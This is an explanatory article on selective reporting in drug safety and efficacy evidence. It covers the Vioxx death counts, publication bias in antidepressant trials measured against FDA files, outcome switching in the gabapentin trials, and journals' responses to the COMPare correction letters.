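# Selective reporting of favorable evidence in regulatory safety submissions

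## What is selective reporting, and who sees safety evidence?

Companies that make drugs, chemicals, cars or AI systems usually test the safety of their own products and report the results to a regulator, the public or both. In April 2001, a statistician at the drug company Merck counted 34 deaths among patients taking its painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in two trials and 12 among patients taking placebo. Merck's report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that July gave 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo, and the agency did not receive the full count until 2003. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) pieced this together in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* from company documents disclosed in a lawsuit.

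Selective reporting happens when a developer passes on favorable results and withholds, delays or recasts unfavorable ones. The developer is whoever makes a product and tests its safety, usually called the sponsor in a drug trial. Selective reporting can happen in the submission, which is the evidence a developer sends a regulator to obtain or keep permission, or afterwards in what the developer publishes. It can change how safe a product looks even when no number is false. For example, Merck's two sets of figures differ because they use different rules about which deaths to count.

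Falsification differs from selective reporting in that it involves recording something nobody observed or altering a record. A nurse who enters a blood pressure without taking it has falsified the record, and an auditor who compares the trial's forms with the hospital's charts may catch it. The same auditor would find nothing wrong with a selectively reported trial, since every entry in it could be true. However, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), the US Department of Health and Human Services rule for research with Public Health Service support, treats omitting data as falsification when it makes the research record inaccurate. Most company-funded trials fall outside that rule.

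Honest mistakes are a separate category. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Research misconduct* (2024) excludes "honest error or differences of opinion" from misconduct, and both are common in drug testing. Staff lose forms, and competent statisticians disagree about which analysis fits a trial. Merck told the FDA that the difference in deaths was most consistent with chance. Outsiders can seldom prove what a company's staff believed, so it is more useful to look at what happened to the results. Mistakes should sometimes favor the product and sometimes count against it, so when omissions keep favoring it, error is a poor explanation, whatever anyone intended.

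Some withholding is also legitimate. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the current international standard for running trials, confidentiality protects a sponsor's proprietary information and participants' identities. Sponsors also "blind" patients and doctors to who is getting the drug, because knowing could bias what they report. These practices need not keep evidence from the regulator. A company seeking approval gives the FDA its manufacturing method, which is kept from competitors, and a file on each patient who died in a trial, identified by a code number instead of a name. Confidentiality becomes harder to defend when a company uses it to keep a safety result from the regulator or from the doctors who prescribe the drug.

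### Why developers test their own products

Drug law puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to sell the drug. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, the company must test its drug and send in the evidence, and the agency's drug center "doesn't actually test drugs itself", apart from limited research on standards. Testing starts well before the agency is involved. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, the company first does laboratory and animal work, then requests permission to test the drug in people, then runs three phases of clinical trials with growing numbers of subjects. The company then compiles the data and analysis itself.

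There are good reasons for companies to run and pay for trials of their own drugs. The company knows the compound and controls the supply. It also profits if the drug succeeds, so it makes sense for the company, not the taxpayer, to bear the cost if the drug fails. A regulator that ran the trials would be judging its own work.

Sponsors have a conflict of interest whenever they decide what counts. Psaty and Kronmal argue that a sponsor's duty to earn a return for its shareholders disqualifies it from monitoring the safety of its own trials, and they want an independent monitoring board for every large trial. The international guideline still leaves that decision to the sponsor, who "may" set up such a committee.

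The regulator receives far more evidence than anyone else outside the company. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists what a company must submit in *Content and format of an NDA* (new drug application). The applicant must provide reports of every investigation of the drug that it has sponsored, with patient-by-patient tabulations and the statistical work behind each controlled trial. It must also include the plan and a short account of the results for each trial it abandoned or has not finished, and relevant information from any other source, including unpublished papers.

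The public gets much less safety evidence than the FDA does, and gets it later. Under the medical device rules in the eCFR, the FDA may not disclose that an application exists before approving it, unless its existence is already public. After approving a drug, the FDA posts its reviewers' medical and statistical reports, but few doctors read them. Sparks (2009) observed in *Prying Open the File Drawer* that FDA reviewers have all the data, while the clinicians who will prescribe the drug do not.

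Researchers who want to know what journals left out start from the FDA's files. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, call the agency's review documents a "gold standard" because companies must report all their middle- and late-stage trials to win approval. This reasoning is persuasive for whether a drug works, which is what they studied. It is less secure for safety, because the FDA can have every trial on file and still have an incomplete count of the deaths in one of them.

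### One trial, from protocol to journal

Suppose a company wants to test a new antidepressant against placebo. Before the study, it writes a protocol stating what the investigators will measure and how the statisticians will analyze it. The protocol specifies a primary outcome, called the primary endpoint in the guideline. This is the one result used to judge whether the drug succeeded, such as the change in patients' scores on a depression scale after eight weeks. Under the guideline, the sponsor should also set in advance the number of patients, the statistical threshold, how missing data will be handled and the conditions for stopping early, and promise that the final report will describe and justify any departure from the analysis plan.

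Choosing one outcome beforehand limits the chance of a false positive. At the usual threshold, a test on a useless drug gives a false positive one time in twenty. If the company measures twenty unrelated outcomes and can pick its favorite afterwards, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real outcomes overlap, so the true figure is usually lower, but still well above 5 percent.

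The sponsor normally enters a study in a public trial registry before the first patient enrolls, so that outsiders can notice if its results are never reported. Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would not publish company trials that were not registered in advance. Once the trial begins, doctors at its sites treat the patients and fill in a case report form for each, and the forms go to the sponsor.

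When the trial ends, the sponsor breaks the blind, runs the analysis and writes a clinical study report, the full account of a trial for regulators, often thousands of pages long. In the 1990s, regulators in several regions agreed on a common format, which the FDA described as a single core report acceptable to all of them. According to ECRIN's *ICH E3 guideline on Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports*, a summary from a European clinical research network, the report's appendices hold the protocol, sample forms and listings of patient data, and the report should be detailed enough for a reader to repeat the key analyses. A sponsor may write a shorter report on a flawed or minor study, but that report must still describe the safety findings in full.

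The report goes into the application, and a team of FDA physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists reviews it. The reviewers have the protocol, so they can check whether the company's headline result is the one it promised to measure, and they may disagree with the company about what the data show. If they are not satisfied, the agency refuses approval in a complete response letter that gives its reasons. The agency generally expects two well-designed trials in support of a drug, so an application with two good trials can succeed even if it also includes several failed ones.

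The journal article, if there is one, comes last. It condenses the clinical study report into a few pages, and the sponsor's employees may be among its authors. Psaty and Kronmal point out that journal editors and peer reviewers typically rely on the article's own description of the study's methods. Most doctors know the trial only through this article.

### Where evidence drops out

Evidence can be lost at four points along this path. Investigators may never record it. The company may record it but not submit it. It may reach the regulator but not a journal, or it may reach a journal in altered form.

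Safety events can go unrecorded because of carelessness or a trial's design. For example, if investigators stop following patients who stop taking the drug, the data will not include a heart attack two months later. The guideline therefore asks sponsors to state in the protocol what information they will collect on patients who drop out. A reanalysis, meaning a fresh analysis of a study's original data, cannot recover events that were never recorded.

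When a company records evidence but does not submit it, only insiders know where to find it. FDA reviewers can compare an application with its protocol, but not with an internal memorandum they have never seen. Outsiders could compare Merck's April memorandum with its July report only because of litigation, and Kronmal had access to both because he was working for a plaintiff's attorney. That connection is a reason to read the article with some care, although its figures come from Merck's own files.

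At the third point, the regulator has the evidence and doctors do not. The resulting pattern, in which whole studies are published or not depending on their results, is called publication bias. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal described the danger in 1979 as the "file drawer problem". In his worst case, journals fill up with the 5 percent of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95 percent sit in researchers' drawers. Publication bias can arise without anyone planning it. Sparks notes that researchers seldom build careers on treatments that failed, companies answer to shareholders, and editors know that readers want to hear about what works. When an article is missing, readers cannot tell whether the sponsor never wrote it or a journal turned it down.

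Altered publication is the hardest loss of evidence for a reader to detect, because the article exists and looks complete. Its most common form is outcome switching, which means reporting a different main result from the one the protocol named, usually a more favorable one. The antidepressant that failed on the eight-week depression score might have done well on a secondary measure such as sleep, and the article can present sleep as the main result. Only a reader with the protocol or the FDA's review would know about the switch. Together, missing and altered studies can distort a whole field. Sparks reports that the published literature on one group of antidepressants overstated the size of the effect by 32 percent.

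### Two kinds of duty

The law deals with these losses through two different duties. The first is the duty to submit evidence to get approval, which the FDA can refuse until the file satisfies it. The applicant must also keep the file current while the agency decides, by sending a safety update four months after applying, another if it reapplies after a refusal, and more whenever the FDA asks. A major advantage of this duty is that a reviewer can check it against a list, because the company had to get permission for its human trials and each one should be in the application.

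The other is a continuing duty to report risks discovered later. The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires a company with an approved drug to tell the FDA of any harm that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of learning about it. The company must also file other reports every quarter for three years and then once a year, and keep its records for ten years. The rule makes explicit that reporting a harm is not an admission that the drug caused it, which removes one motive for withholding reports.

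The continuing duty to report harms leaves more to the company's judgment. An "unexpected" harm is one that is absent from the drug's current label, or more severe or specific than the label indicates, so a vague warning about liver enzymes does not excuse a company from promptly reporting liver failure. But when the harm turns up in a study that the company runs after approval, the 15-day deadline applies only if the company, which has a stake in the answer, concludes that the drug may reasonably have caused it.

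Results from unpublished trials can take even longer to reach regulators. Under the eCFR's *Other postmarketing reports*, a company's annual report must summarize completed trials that it has not published, but a trial counts as completed only a year after it concludes. With the wait for the next annual report and the 60 days allowed for filing it, a summary can arrive more than two years after the trial concludes. Significant new safety information is supposed to go into the annual report sooner, but the company again makes the first judgment about whether a finding is significant.

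Enforcement also differs before and after approval. The FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting Compliance Program* describes how inspectors examine companies' records of adverse events, and the agency may withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to keep records or make reports. That penalty is awkward to use because it also takes the drug away from patients it helps. Before approval, delay costs the company sales, but once the drug is on the market, promptly reporting a new danger can only cost the company money. The imbalance is greater for American cars because carmakers certify their own vehicles without prior approval from the safety regulator, so oversight depends almost entirely on what they report once the cars are on the road.

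## How far did journals overstate antidepressants?

Antidepressants are probably the best-documented case of the gap between the FDA's files and the medical journals. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who used to review psychiatric drugs for the FDA, led much of the work. It started from the agency's list of trials, which existed before anyone knew the results.

### The FDA's files as a list of trials

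Turner (2004), in *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database*, notes that the FDA receives the protocol before a trial starts, and that its reviewers often rerun the analysis from the raw data when the company applies for approval. If a company drops an unfavorable trial from its application or replaces a bad result with a better one, reviewers can therefore check the application against the original plan.

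Turner's example was Paxil CR, a slow-release form of the antidepressant paroxetine, as a treatment for panic disorder. According to a review article in a journal, the drug had "demonstrated efficacy in three well designed studies". The FDA's statistician had found only one strongly positive study. In the second, the main analysis gave a P value of 0.38, although a secondary analysis gave 0.039. The third was negative on both. (A P value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the drug did nothing, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as a success.)

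Anyone can look for missing trials this way, though it takes some patience. The FDA's medical review of a drug should contain a table of all its trials. Turner (2013), in *How to access and process FDA drug approval packages*, found the table for Effexor XR (venlafaxine), which starts on page 57 of the second of two long files. One of the drug's three main trials, study 367, was in the table but had not been published in a journal. Neither dose it tested had beaten placebo.

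The list has gaps. The FDA posts reviews only for drugs it has approved, and often only for the first condition a drug was approved to treat. For drugs approved before 1997, researchers have to file a request and wait. The files also leave out most trials funded by governments and foundations, as well as foreign trials of drugs whose makers never sought American approval. These gaps don't matter much for identifying the trials a company ran to get an antidepressant approved in the United States, because the list of those trials is close to complete.

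### What reached the journals

In 2008, Turner and colleagues compared FDA files with journal articles for 12 antidepressants the agency had approved since 1987, including Prozac, Zoloft and Paxil. The files covered 74 short-term, placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. For each trial, the researchers recorded the FDA's verdict on the primary outcome. The label "questionable" covered trials in which the drug missed its primary outcome but did well on several others, and trials too flawed to show whether the drug worked. The researchers then looked for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer when they could not find one.

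| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Journal articles covered 51 trials and presented 48 of them (94 percent) as positive. The FDA had counted 38 of 74 trials (51 percent) as positive. Part of the difference came from 23 trials that were never published, and part came from 11 articles whose most prominent result was a favorable one that the protocol had not named as primary.

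The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153, so small size does not explain why they went unpublished. The count of 23 unpublished trials may be slightly high because the researchers excluded articles that covered several trials at once, and a few of the 23 had probably appeared in such articles.

Even the negative trials that did reach a journal were easy to overlook. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to the original 74 and read the published abstracts. Only four of the 77 published trials came with an unambiguous statement that the drug had not beaten placebo in that trial. Other researchers also cited the positive trials about three times as often as the negative ones.

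### From a P value to an effect size

Counting successful trials is a crude way to measure a drug, because a trial that barely misses the threshold counts the same as one in which the drug did nothing. Turner and colleagues therefore also calculated an effect size for each trial. This is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the spread (standard deviation) of patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

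The articles and the FDA reviews did not always give the averages and standard deviations, but they usually gave a P value and the number of patients. From those the researchers could recover the t statistic, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, and then the effect size, g:

g = t × √(1/n_drug + 1/n_placebo)

The standard error is the standard deviation multiplied by that same square root, so multiplying t by the root cancels it and leaves the difference divided by the standard deviation.

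In a trial with 75 patients on the drug and 75 on placebo, a t of 2.0 corresponds to a P value just under 0.05. The square root of 1/75 + 1/75 is 0.163, so g is 2.0 × 0.163, or about 0.33. A trial of this size, which was typical for the older antidepressants, needs a measured effect of about a third of a standard deviation to count as a success.

Turner and colleagues pooled the trials and found an average effect size of 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, which gives the 32 percent overstatement that Sparks reported. In the FDA's data, the effect size was 0.37 for published trials and 0.15 for unpublished ones. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore explains the increase from 0.31 to 0.37, and favorable reporting of the published trials explains most or all of the increase from 0.37 to 0.41.

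A true effect of 0.31 also explains why so many trials failed. With 75 patients per group, slightly under half of trials would succeed, which is close to the share the FDA counted as positive. If the true effect were 0.41, about 70 percent would succeed. Forty-eight successes in 51 published trials is more than either effect size would plausibly produce, so a statistically minded reader had reason to be suspicious from the journals alone.

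For the same reason, a failed trial does not show that a drug is useless, as Turner and colleagues noted. When they pooled all the trials of each drug, each of the 12 beat placebo. But the difference may be too small for patients to notice. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* describes an analysis of FDA files on six of these drugs, in which the psychologist Irving Kirsch and colleagues found an average advantage over placebo of less than 2 points on the Hamilton scale, a standard depression rating that runs to about 50 points.

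The overstatement also varied by drug. It was 11 percent for Paxil CR, which had an effect size of 0.32 in the FDA's files and 0.36 in the journals, and 69 percent for Serzone (nefazodone), which had 0.26 in the files and 0.44 in the journals. A doctor choosing between the two from the journals would have thought Serzone the stronger drug, although its effect size in the FDA's data was slightly smaller.

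The overstatement also harmed researchers planning new trials. To have an 80 percent chance of success, a trial needs about 95 patients per group if the effect size is 0.41, as the journals reported, but about 165 if it is 0.31. Researchers who relied on the journals would have recruited too few patients, with a good chance that their trials would fail.

### Who left the trials out?

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to write up the negative trials or journals had turned them down. Some of the trials may have had flaws that made them poor candidates for publication. The researchers answered that large companies with ample money and staff had designed these trials to international guidelines and owed the trials' patients a public reason for not publishing.

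Later evidence points more toward the companies as the source of the gaps. De Vries and colleagues found that all 25 trials completed in 2004 or later had been published in journals, including nine with negative results. Editors were evidently willing to print negative results when they received them. But they may have been less willing in the 1990s, and new trial registration rules arrived around 2004, so this does not settle who was to blame for the older gaps.

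Trials go unpublished even when no drug company stands to gain. Of 55 trials of psychotherapy for depression funded by the US National Institutes of Health, 13 were never published in a journal, and these showed markedly smaller effects than the rest. Academics also lose interest in disappointing results, although they rarely control every trial of a treatment, as the maker of a new drug usually does.

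### Did newer drugs do better?

Turner and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2022 for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, with 30 trials and 13,747 patients. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven appeared as negative and six did not appear. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine (Pristiq), appeared only as a combined analysis with a favorable headline. That analysis used a different method to account for dropouts. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the original method, the effect size was 0.10, which was not statistically significant.

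By this count, journals openly reported 47 percent of the newer negative trials and 11 percent of the older ones. The 11 percent comes from the 2022 paper, which gives 4 of 37 older trials, while the 2008 paper gives 3 of 36, or 8 percent. Neither paper explains the difference. Both give the same total of openly reported trials, 40 of 74, so the researchers most likely moved one published trial from the positive to the negative column. The change does not affect the conclusion.

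Journals also overstated the benefit less for the newer drugs. The average effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the files, a gap of 0.05 compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. When the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the average was 0.33 in both. But this narrower analysis leaves out many of the doses that did poorly, because the FDA decides which doses to approve partly by how well they did in the trials.

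The improvement was also uneven. Journals transparently reported every trial of the two newest drugs, vortioxetine and levomilnacipran. All the reporting problems involved the other two drugs, and none of the six unpublished trials had an entry in a public registry. With only four drugs, a change in one or two companies' reporting practices could account for much of the improvement.

### The case of vilazodone

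Unpublished trials made vilazodone (Viibryd), which the FDA approved in January 2011, look more effective in journals than it did in the fuller evidence. Journals published its maker's two positive trials, which had 877 patients, but none of the five earlier trials, which had 2,050 patients and were not positive. One reviewer of the drug later called those five "astonishingly unfavorable". Adding the unpublished trials, except for one whose doses did not fit the approved range, cut the effect size from 0.28 to 0.16.

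The company had a partial defense, because FDA's *Cross Discipline Team Leader Review* of vilazodone classed two of the five trials as negative and three as "failed". In a failed trial, an established drug included as a check also does no better than placebo, so the trial could not have detected a benefit even if there was one. The distinction is reasonable, but it gives companies a convenient label for unfavorable results. A 2015 FDA memorandum on another antidepressant, gepirone, lists four trials that the agency's reviewers considered negative and the sponsor considered failed. Even without the three failed vilazodone trials, the record includes two positive trials and two negative ones, and only the positive ones appeared in journals.

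The FDA knew all this, but the evidence did not reach doctors. *Vilazodone* (Laughren, Gobburu and colleagues, 2011), an account of the drug's approval written by FDA staff, lists the raw data from every trial in the development program among its sources.

### Schizophrenia and anxiety

Journals overstated antipsychotics less than antidepressants. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* (Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley, 2012) examined 24 trials of eight drugs for schizophrenia. The four unpublished trials had an average effect size half that of the published ones. But the overall effect size was 0.48 in the journals and 0.44 in the FDA's files, and this 8 percent overstatement could easily be chance. Antipsychotics work better than antidepressants, so fewer of their trials fail and companies have fewer unfavorable results to withhold.

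That 8 percent covers only comparisons with placebo, so it leaves out one of the most useful results in the files. An unpublished trial of ziprasidone (Geodon) with more than 400 patients found the drug better than placebo but worse than haloperidol, a much older drug. The FDA worried that ziprasidone could disturb the heart's rhythm, and in 1998 it refused approval, partly because the drug had shown no advantage that would justify the risk. It later approved the drug after its advisers recommended approval. The trial counts as a success against placebo, but a doctor choosing between the two drugs would have wanted to see it.

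According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Review identifies reporting bias in anxiety disorder trials*, the published literature overstated the effect size of antidepressants for anxiety by 15 percent. Journals published 40 of 41 positive trials, compared with 9 of 16 negative ones. Six of those nine had a switched outcome or a conclusion more favorable than the results.

All of these comparisons concern benefits. The evidence on harms is thinner but points the same way. In the 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues mention their earlier finding that journal reports of serious adverse events in the older antidepressant trials were often incomplete and inconsistent with the FDA's information. If journals understate harms as well as overstating benefits, they distort the balance between the two by more than the 32 percent suggests.

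### Two successes are enough

The FDA approved vilazodone despite five unsuccessful trials because the drug met the agency's traditional rule of two positive trials. The agency could apply this rule literally, as it did with the schizophrenia drug iloperidone (Fanapt). At first, the FDA judged only one of iloperidone's three trials positive and asked for another. The company ran a fourth, limited to patients with schizophrenia, and it succeeded. In 2008, the FDA still refused approval because it now wanted two successes in that group. When the company appealed, the agency reanalyzed the older trials without the patients who had a related illness, schizoaffective disorder. One trial that had failed now succeeded, and the one that had originally succeeded now failed. Counting the fourth, the drug had two positive trials, and the FDA approved it in May 2009.

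Requiring two successful trials is statistically sound. A useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of beating placebo by a statistically significant margin in any one trial, since half of all false positives favor the placebo. Over seven trials, the number vilazodone had, the chance of at least one such false success is about 16 percent, but the chance of two or more is only about 1 percent.

This makes the FDA's recent change of policy important. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), written by two of the agency's leaders, sets out a new default of one main trial plus confirmatory evidence, which could come from animal studies, related drugs or records of ordinary medical care. The law firm Arnold & Porter summarizes the draft guidance that followed in June in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*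 (2026). Good confirmatory evidence may make up for the missing second trial. But when a company needs only one successful trial, it matters more how many others it ran, and doctors will need to know that as much as the FDA does.

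## How is a failed study published as a success?

Eleven of the older antidepressant trials were published as positive although the FDA had not judged them positive. This did not require inventing data. A trial produces dozens of results, and its authors choose which to put first, which patients to count and how to word the summary.

### The odds of a lucky result

A trial that measures many outcomes can produce a significant result by luck even if the drug does nothing. With ten unrelated outcomes, each tested at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The chance of at least one that favors the drug is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 percent, and it rises to about 40 percent with twenty outcomes.

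A trial can easily have twenty possible outcomes. In *Evidence that multiplicity in outcome definitions could introduce selective outcome reporting*, Fusco, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues list five things that a full outcome definition needs: the domain (such as pain), the measure, the metric, the method of aggregation and the time. A trial might record pain on two scales at five visits. For each scale and visit, the statisticians could use the final score or the change since the start, and compare either group averages or the share of patients who did well. That makes 2 × 5 × 2 × 2, or 40, possible outcomes. They overlap heavily, so they offer fewer than 40 separate chances of a lucky result, but a protocol that just says "pain" lets the statisticians choose among all of them after seeing the results.

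### How Pfizer published gabapentin

The most detailed record of these choices concerns gabapentin (Neurontin), an epilepsy drug that Pfizer acquired with Parke-Davis in 2000. Consumers and health insurers sued Pfizer over its marketing of the drug for conditions the FDA had not approved, and in 2008 the case made thousands of pages of internal documents public. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* (Vedula, Goldman and colleagues, 2012) describes "marketing assessments" in which staff compared two plans: seeking FDA approval for a new use, or running trials and publishing the results. Staff recommended publishing for migraine, bipolar disorder and neuropathic pain (pain from nerve damage), and for migraine they added "if positive". Under that plan, no FDA reviewer would compare the trials with their protocols, and doctors would have only the articles.

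The simplest technique is to replace the primary outcome. In 2009, Vedula and colleagues compared the company's protocols and internal reports with the articles on 12 published trials of gabapentin. The primary outcomes differed in eight of them, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The protocols named 21 primary outcomes, of which the articles omitted six and demoted four to secondary outcomes. Of the 28 primary outcomes in the articles, 12 were new. When gabapentin missed the primary outcome in the protocol, the company either did not publish the trial in full or published it with a different primary outcome. Similarly, the article on Study 329 described the antidepressant paroxetine as effective in adolescents, although the drug had missed the trial's primary outcomes.

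Authors can also keep the outcome but change which patients they analyze. The usual safeguard is an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in the group to which the trial assigned them, including those who quit. Without it, the analysis may count only the people in the drug group who tolerated the drug. The epidemiologist Kay Dickersin gave examples in her expert report for the plaintiffs, *Reporting and other biases in studies of Neurontin* (2008). In one migraine trial, gabapentin failed according to the internal report, but the published article gave a significant result for patients who had kept to a stable dose of 2,400 mg a day. In a bipolar trial, the published analysis excluded about half the patients, some of them for "lack of efficacy", but the article still called it intention-to-treat.

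Researchers can also make a failed trial look successful by choosing which time points to report. Dickersin objected that the drug's advantage in Serpell's neuropathic pain trial was significant only at selected times, not at the one specified in the protocol.

A company can also obscure a failed trial by pooling it with more favorable ones. Study 945-224 tested three doses of gabapentin for diabetic nerve pain, and by February 2000 an internal report had recorded that it missed its primary outcome. A marketing manager wrote that the department was "not interested at all" in publishing it. The results appeared in January 2003 in a review article that combined five of the company's trials and claimed an overall benefit. Pooling is sound if analysts include every trial, as Turner and colleagues did with the FDA's files, but here the company chose the five. In the company's partial defense,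 the review did give each trial's results, and the company had submitted the trial to two journals in 2002 without success.

Publishing a favorable trial more than once gives its result extra weight. The migraine trial with the stable-dose analysis appeared in two nearly identical conference abstracts, and neither cited the other, so a reader adding up the evidence could have counted it twice.

When a trial's results are unfavorable, its authors can still describe them favorably. Researchers call this spin, and Vedula and colleagues found it in publications from eight of the 12 trials. Some authors explained away the failure, for example by blaming a high response to placebo. Others put a successful secondary outcome in the conclusions. One team called gabapentin effective for bipolar disorder after a study with no comparison group. Someone in an email exchange about a conference poster,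 with the subject line "spinning Serpell", asked how to make the overall picture "sound better than it looks on the graphs". Dickersin thought the abstract's conclusion was the most important place for spin because many doctors read nothing else.

Pfizer denied trying to mislead doctors. In a statement in ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*, it correctly pointed out that the 2009 comparison grew out of a report written for litigation. People who worked on the case also helped write the 2012 paper, although Dickersin directed her fee to a university fund. Some of the trial's researchers objected too. In *Reporting of Trials of Gabapentin*, a letter to the journal, Gordh, Jensen and Kalso (2010) denied that their article on nerve injury pain had introduced any new primary outcome.

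The count of eight also depends on what qualifies as a change. In her 2008 report, Dickersin wrote that the articles mostly stated their primary outcomes accurately but gave more attention to the secondary ones. The stricter 2009 count included articles that failed to separate primary from secondary outcomes. Whatever the count, the emails show marketing staff deciding when, and whether, doctors would see a failed trial.

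### How common is switching?

Lawsuits expose unusual cases. To measure ordinary practice, *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) used protocols kept by the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg, which had to approve trials in advance. The study covered 102 trials from 1994 and 1995 that had been published in journals. These trials had 3,736 outcomes in total, with a median of 27 per trial.

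Eighty-two of the trials named a primary outcome in the protocol or the article. In 51 of them (62 percent), the authors had changed, added or dropped at least one, and none of the articles mentioned it. Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left out any outcomes. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, but the documents showed that all 42 had.

These changes did not consistently make the trials look better. In 16 of the 51 trials they favored a statistically significant result, in 14 they favored a non-significant one, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Authors may have dropped a significant result because it favored the control group, and some protocols were vague. A changed primary outcome is therefore a reason to look closer, but it does not prove manipulation.

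The bias is clearer in which results the authors reported fully. Chan and colleagues called an outcome fully reported if another researcher could include it in a pooled analysis. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant benefits as for non-significant ones, equivalent to fully reporting 71 percent of the significant results and 50 percent of the others. The size of the bias did not vary noticeably with the trial's source of funding, so it is not limited to drug companies.

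The best recent estimate is that about one trial in four changes its primary outcome. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024), a study of gastroenterology and liver journals, compared 285 articles with their registry entries and found a major discrepancy in 76 (27 percent). Of these, 32 had changed the time of measurement and 21 had dropped a registered primary outcome. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (2024) found that the primary outcomes were entirely different in 27 percent of 466 articles and partly different in another 21 percent, and that only four articles explained why.

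One in four is much lower than Chan's 62 percent, but that does not show that reporting has improved. Registry entries contain less detail than protocols, so some changes can't be detected from them. The gastroenterology study also excluded 27 trials whose registered outcomes were too vague to check.

### Missing harms

In the Danish trials, authors incompletely reported a median of 65 percent of harm outcomes per trial, compared with 50 percent of benefit outcomes. The odds of full reporting were 4.7 times as high for statistically significant harms as for other harms, but this estimate comes from only 18 trials and is very uncertain. *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, a later study that surveyed authors, estimated this odds ratio at 1.9.

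The authors seem to have given full numbers for the clearest harms, but most trials are too small to show a rare harm clearly. If one of 75 patients on placebo has a heart attack and four of 75 on the drug do, the difference is not significant. Ten trials with these results would total 10 heart attacks on placebo and 40 on the drug, which would be very strong evidence of harm. But nobody can add up the heart attacks if authors report only that the groups did not differ significantly.

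Journal articles can also omit serious harms. In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) found that the company's reports on the flu drug Tamiflu included serious adverse events that were missing from the journal articles. A company can also count harms in a way that favors its drug, as Merck did with deaths among patients taking Vioxx.

### Would journals correct the record?

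CONSORT, the standard checklist for trial reports, requires authors to report every planned outcome and to declare and explain any change. In 2015, an Oxford team called COMPare tested whether five leading journals listed as CONSORT endorsers would enforce this. The team checked all 67 trials that the journals published over six weeks and sent a correction letter for each of the 58 (87 percent) with an undeclared discrepancy (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*).

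| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared outcomes added | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 4 of 9 | 32 | 5 | 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 1 of 4 | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 18 of 22 | 53 | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 24 of 34 | 192 | 20 | 16 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 27 of 28 | 63 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 | 365 | 58 | 23 |

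The 87 percent overstates how many trials were misleading, because a single missing secondary outcome was enough to prompt a letter. Thirteen trials (19 percent) had the more serious failing of leaving out a planned primary outcome. The New England Journal had the best record on primary outcomes but rejected every letter.

The editors of Annals replied that planning outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship". A plan can turn out to be wrong, since researchers may find that they cannot measure an outcome, or new evidence may discredit it. But CONSORT allows authors to change outcomes if they declare the changes, and COMPare counted declared changes as correct. Authors had declared only 14 percent of the outcomes they added.

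The New England Journal and JAMA cited lack of space as a reason for omitting planned outcomes. This is a weak excuse, because the articles added an average of more than five unplanned outcomes per trial. The New England Journal also argued that readers could compare the article with the protocol themselves. This was possible for 19 of its 22 trials, which had a public protocol from before the trial, but the comparison took COMPare between one and seven hours per trial.

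The Annals editors had a stronger point when they called registry entries vague and outdated and said they relied on protocols. For one trial, COMPare found that two registries and a protocol each listed different planned outcomes. However, none of the five Annals trials had a publicly available protocol from before the trial began, so nobody outside the journal could check the editors' work.

Some researchers gave better replies. In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) reviewed responses from 20 teams. One team, which had tested drugs for resistant high blood pressure, said it had finalized its outcomes before anyone saw the unblinded data. If so, the team could not have chosen them based on the results, which answers the charge of bias. The article should still have reported the change, because readers had no way to know when it happened.

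Another team complained that COMPare exaggerated the problem by counting each time point as a separate outcome. This is fair when an article reports the results for every time point, as that team's did, but not when it reports only the time point with the best result.

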